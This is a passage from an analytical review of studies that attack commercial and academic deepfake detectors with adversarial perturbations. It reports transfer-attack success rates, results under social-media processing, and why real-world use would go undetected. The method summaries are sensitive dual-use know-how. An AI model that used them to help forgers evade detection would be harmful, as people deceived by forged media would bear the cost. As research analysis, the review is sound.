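Tests of forgery detectors in use have mostly used still images. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) attacked Hive's commercial detector using its free web page, which limited them to 200 images. They computed the perturbations on four academic detectors together and randomly resized the image during the search, a form of expectation over transformation. The table gives averages over two image collections.

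| Measure | No attack | 4 gray levels | 8 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.989 | 0.868 | 0.766 |
| Fakes caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | 99% | 62% | 30% |

Hive confirmed the results, which show that a perturbation can transfer from public detectors to a commercial one. But the last row probably overstates how easily a forger could evade the commercial detector. Mavali and colleagues perturbed the real images as well as the fakes, pushing each towards the wrong label, whereas a forger cannot alter other people's photographs. Perturbing the real images raises their scores, so the tester has to set a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, and more fakes then fall below it.

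Hive's recommended threshold gives a better measure of evasion. On one of the two collections, the detector still caught 72% of the fakes with perturbations of four gray levels and 82% with eight. That increase may be chance, since it amounts to about five images if half of the collection's 100 images were fake. The share of real images the detector passed fell from 82.0% to 69.4% with the larger perturbation, so its main effect on that collection was to get real images flagged as fake.

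The researchers also simulated what happens to an image on social media. Typical processing shrank it to 75% of its size and compressed it as a JPEG. Severe processing added blur and noise, shrank the image to half its size and compressed it much more heavily. They did not upload images to live platforms, partly because that would have broken the terms of service. The next table gives the average AUC of the four academic detectors at a budget of eight gray levels.

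| Attack | No processing | Typical | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD on one other detector | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| PGD on several detectors | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| PGD on several, with random resizing | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Search with up to 500 queries | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

Processing weakens the detector as well as the attack, so each figure has to be compared with the first row of the same column. After severe processing, most attacks lower the AUC by 0.10 to 0.17, and only the attack with random resizing remains far more damaging. The universal perturbation loses much of its effect even under typical processing. Video re-encoding also affected the CivicBench attacks unevenly.

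The near-zero values need some caution because the paper's text and table disagree. For PGD on several detectors, the text gives an average of 0.140 and the table gives 0.001. For the version with resizing, the text gives 0.020 and the table 0.000, and for the universal perturbation, the text gives 0.368 and the table 0.076. The paper states that the attacker left the target detector out of the computation. Both sets of numbers show a severe failure, but they differ on how much an attack weakens when it transfers to the target.

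Mavali and colleagues then replaced the encoder of one academic detector with a version hardened at four gray levels. Its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.844 on unattacked images but rose from 0.001 to 0.722 under the attack with random resizing.

In a second test, reported in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), BitMind evaluated the image detector it offers to customers. The attacked images came from *RAID* (2025), a public collection whose perturbations were computed on several detectors at once so that they also work on others. The detector's AUC fell from 0.969 on clean images to 0.894 at a perturbation size of eight gray levels, 0.821 at 16 and 0.695 at 32.

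Miyachi and Uys describe this as graceful degradation, but detection falls more steeply at a threshold a platform might use. With false alarms held at 1%, the detector caught 71% of clean fakes, 44% with perturbations of eight gray levels, 26% at 16 and 11% at 32. People would notice many of the largest perturbations, but eight levels is a common limit in laboratory attacks. The *RAID* images were not made to fool this detector, and an attacker who could query it might do better.

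Neither study attacked a commercial video detector. The argument that such products are vulnerable is based on laboratory attacks on published video detectors and on attacks that transferred to commercial image detectors.

### Missed fakes without an attack

Commercial detectors also miss many fakes that nobody has perturbed to fool them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, along with audio and images, that people flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The material came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. The table gives AUCs for video detectors. The researchers retrained detectors on 60% of the collection and tested on the rest.

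| Video detector | Its developers' test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Best of six commercial models | not given | 0.79 | not tested |

The best commercial video model classified 78% of the clips correctly, and the best image model 82% of the images. People tended to submit material they could not judge themselves, so these figures probably understate accuracy on everyday content. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90%, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, since two labellers can make the same mistake.

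Much of this failure came from unfamiliar material. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, which most current video generators use. Retraining narrowed that gap to 5.4%. Clips remained difficult if they mixed real and fake faces or if the forger had altered something other than a face.

Results from 2026 suggest that frequent retraining helps but that detectors still make many errors. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.822, slightly above the best commercial model of 2024. At its standard threshold, it caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the real clips. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of the real clips, it caught 24% of the fakes.

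Miyachi and Uys also compared three versions of the video detector on clips from newer generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The November 2025 version had an AUC of 0.864, and the April 2026 version had 0.936. The later versions were trained on output from the same families of generators, so the comparison measures the benefit of retraining, not how well a detector works on generators absent from its training data.

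BitMind gets its training material from an open contest that pays participants more when their fakes fool current detectors. The April version of its detector caught 80% of 17,039 contest videos from more than two months later. These videos fall between ordinary fakes and adversarial attacks, because participants look for output that detectors miss but can find it by choosing a generator and its settings, without computing a perturbation. Some participants do not disclose their methods.

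To tell whether an adversarial perturbation caused a detector to miss a fake, a researcher needs the same item with and without the perturbation. Mavali and colleagues had such pairs, but the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were collected from the internet without them. A few of the clips that detectors missed in that dataset could therefore contain deliberate perturbations without anyone knowing.

### Use outside research

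None of these studies documents a criminal or propagandist using an adversarial perturbation against a forgery detector or a car. Researchers carried out the attacks, and two teams, Wang and colleagues and Mavali and colleagues, reported their findings to the companies concerned. In UC San Diego's 2021 announcement of the work by Hussain and colleagues, *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*, Hussain said that such attacks "could be a real-world threat". Her team withheld its code to keep it from hostile users, but Mavali and colleagues have since published theirs.

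Mavali and colleagues cite an FBI estimate of nearly $893 million in reported losses in 2025 from complaints involving AI. Scammers used fake profiles, cloned voices, forged documents and videos of public figures. The estimate does not show how many of these fakes were run through a detector, or whether any contained an adversarial perturbation.

Even a long period without a reported case would be weak evidence that nobody uses these attacks. When an attack succeeds, the detector passes the file as real, so the platform has no reason to examine it. If someone later exposes the fake, ordinary detector error is the more obvious explanation, since the best commercial video model in Deepfake-Eval-2024 misjudged 22% of clips. A perturbation of a few gray levels is invisible, and re-encoding may have removed part of it from the copy that investigators receive. If each use had a 1% chance of being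 recognised and made public, there would still be a 37% chance that a hundred uses produced no report.

Companies also have reasons to keep weaknesses private. Wang and colleagues agreed not to identify the cars, and contracts required Chandra and colleagues to conceal which commercial detector produced which result.

Attacks on road signs are somewhat easier to discover, because the pattern has to be visible and stays on the sign until someone removes it. But a driver would notice only a missing or wrong symbol on the dashboard, and a passer-by might take the stickers for graffiti. Someone would have to inspect the sign and test it on the same model of car to link the stickers to the dashboard error.

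Adversarial attacks may also be rare in practice because forgers do not need them. When an ordinary fake has a good chance of passing, computing a perturbation adds work for little gain. That would change if detectors became better at catching ordinary fakes without becoming harder to attack.
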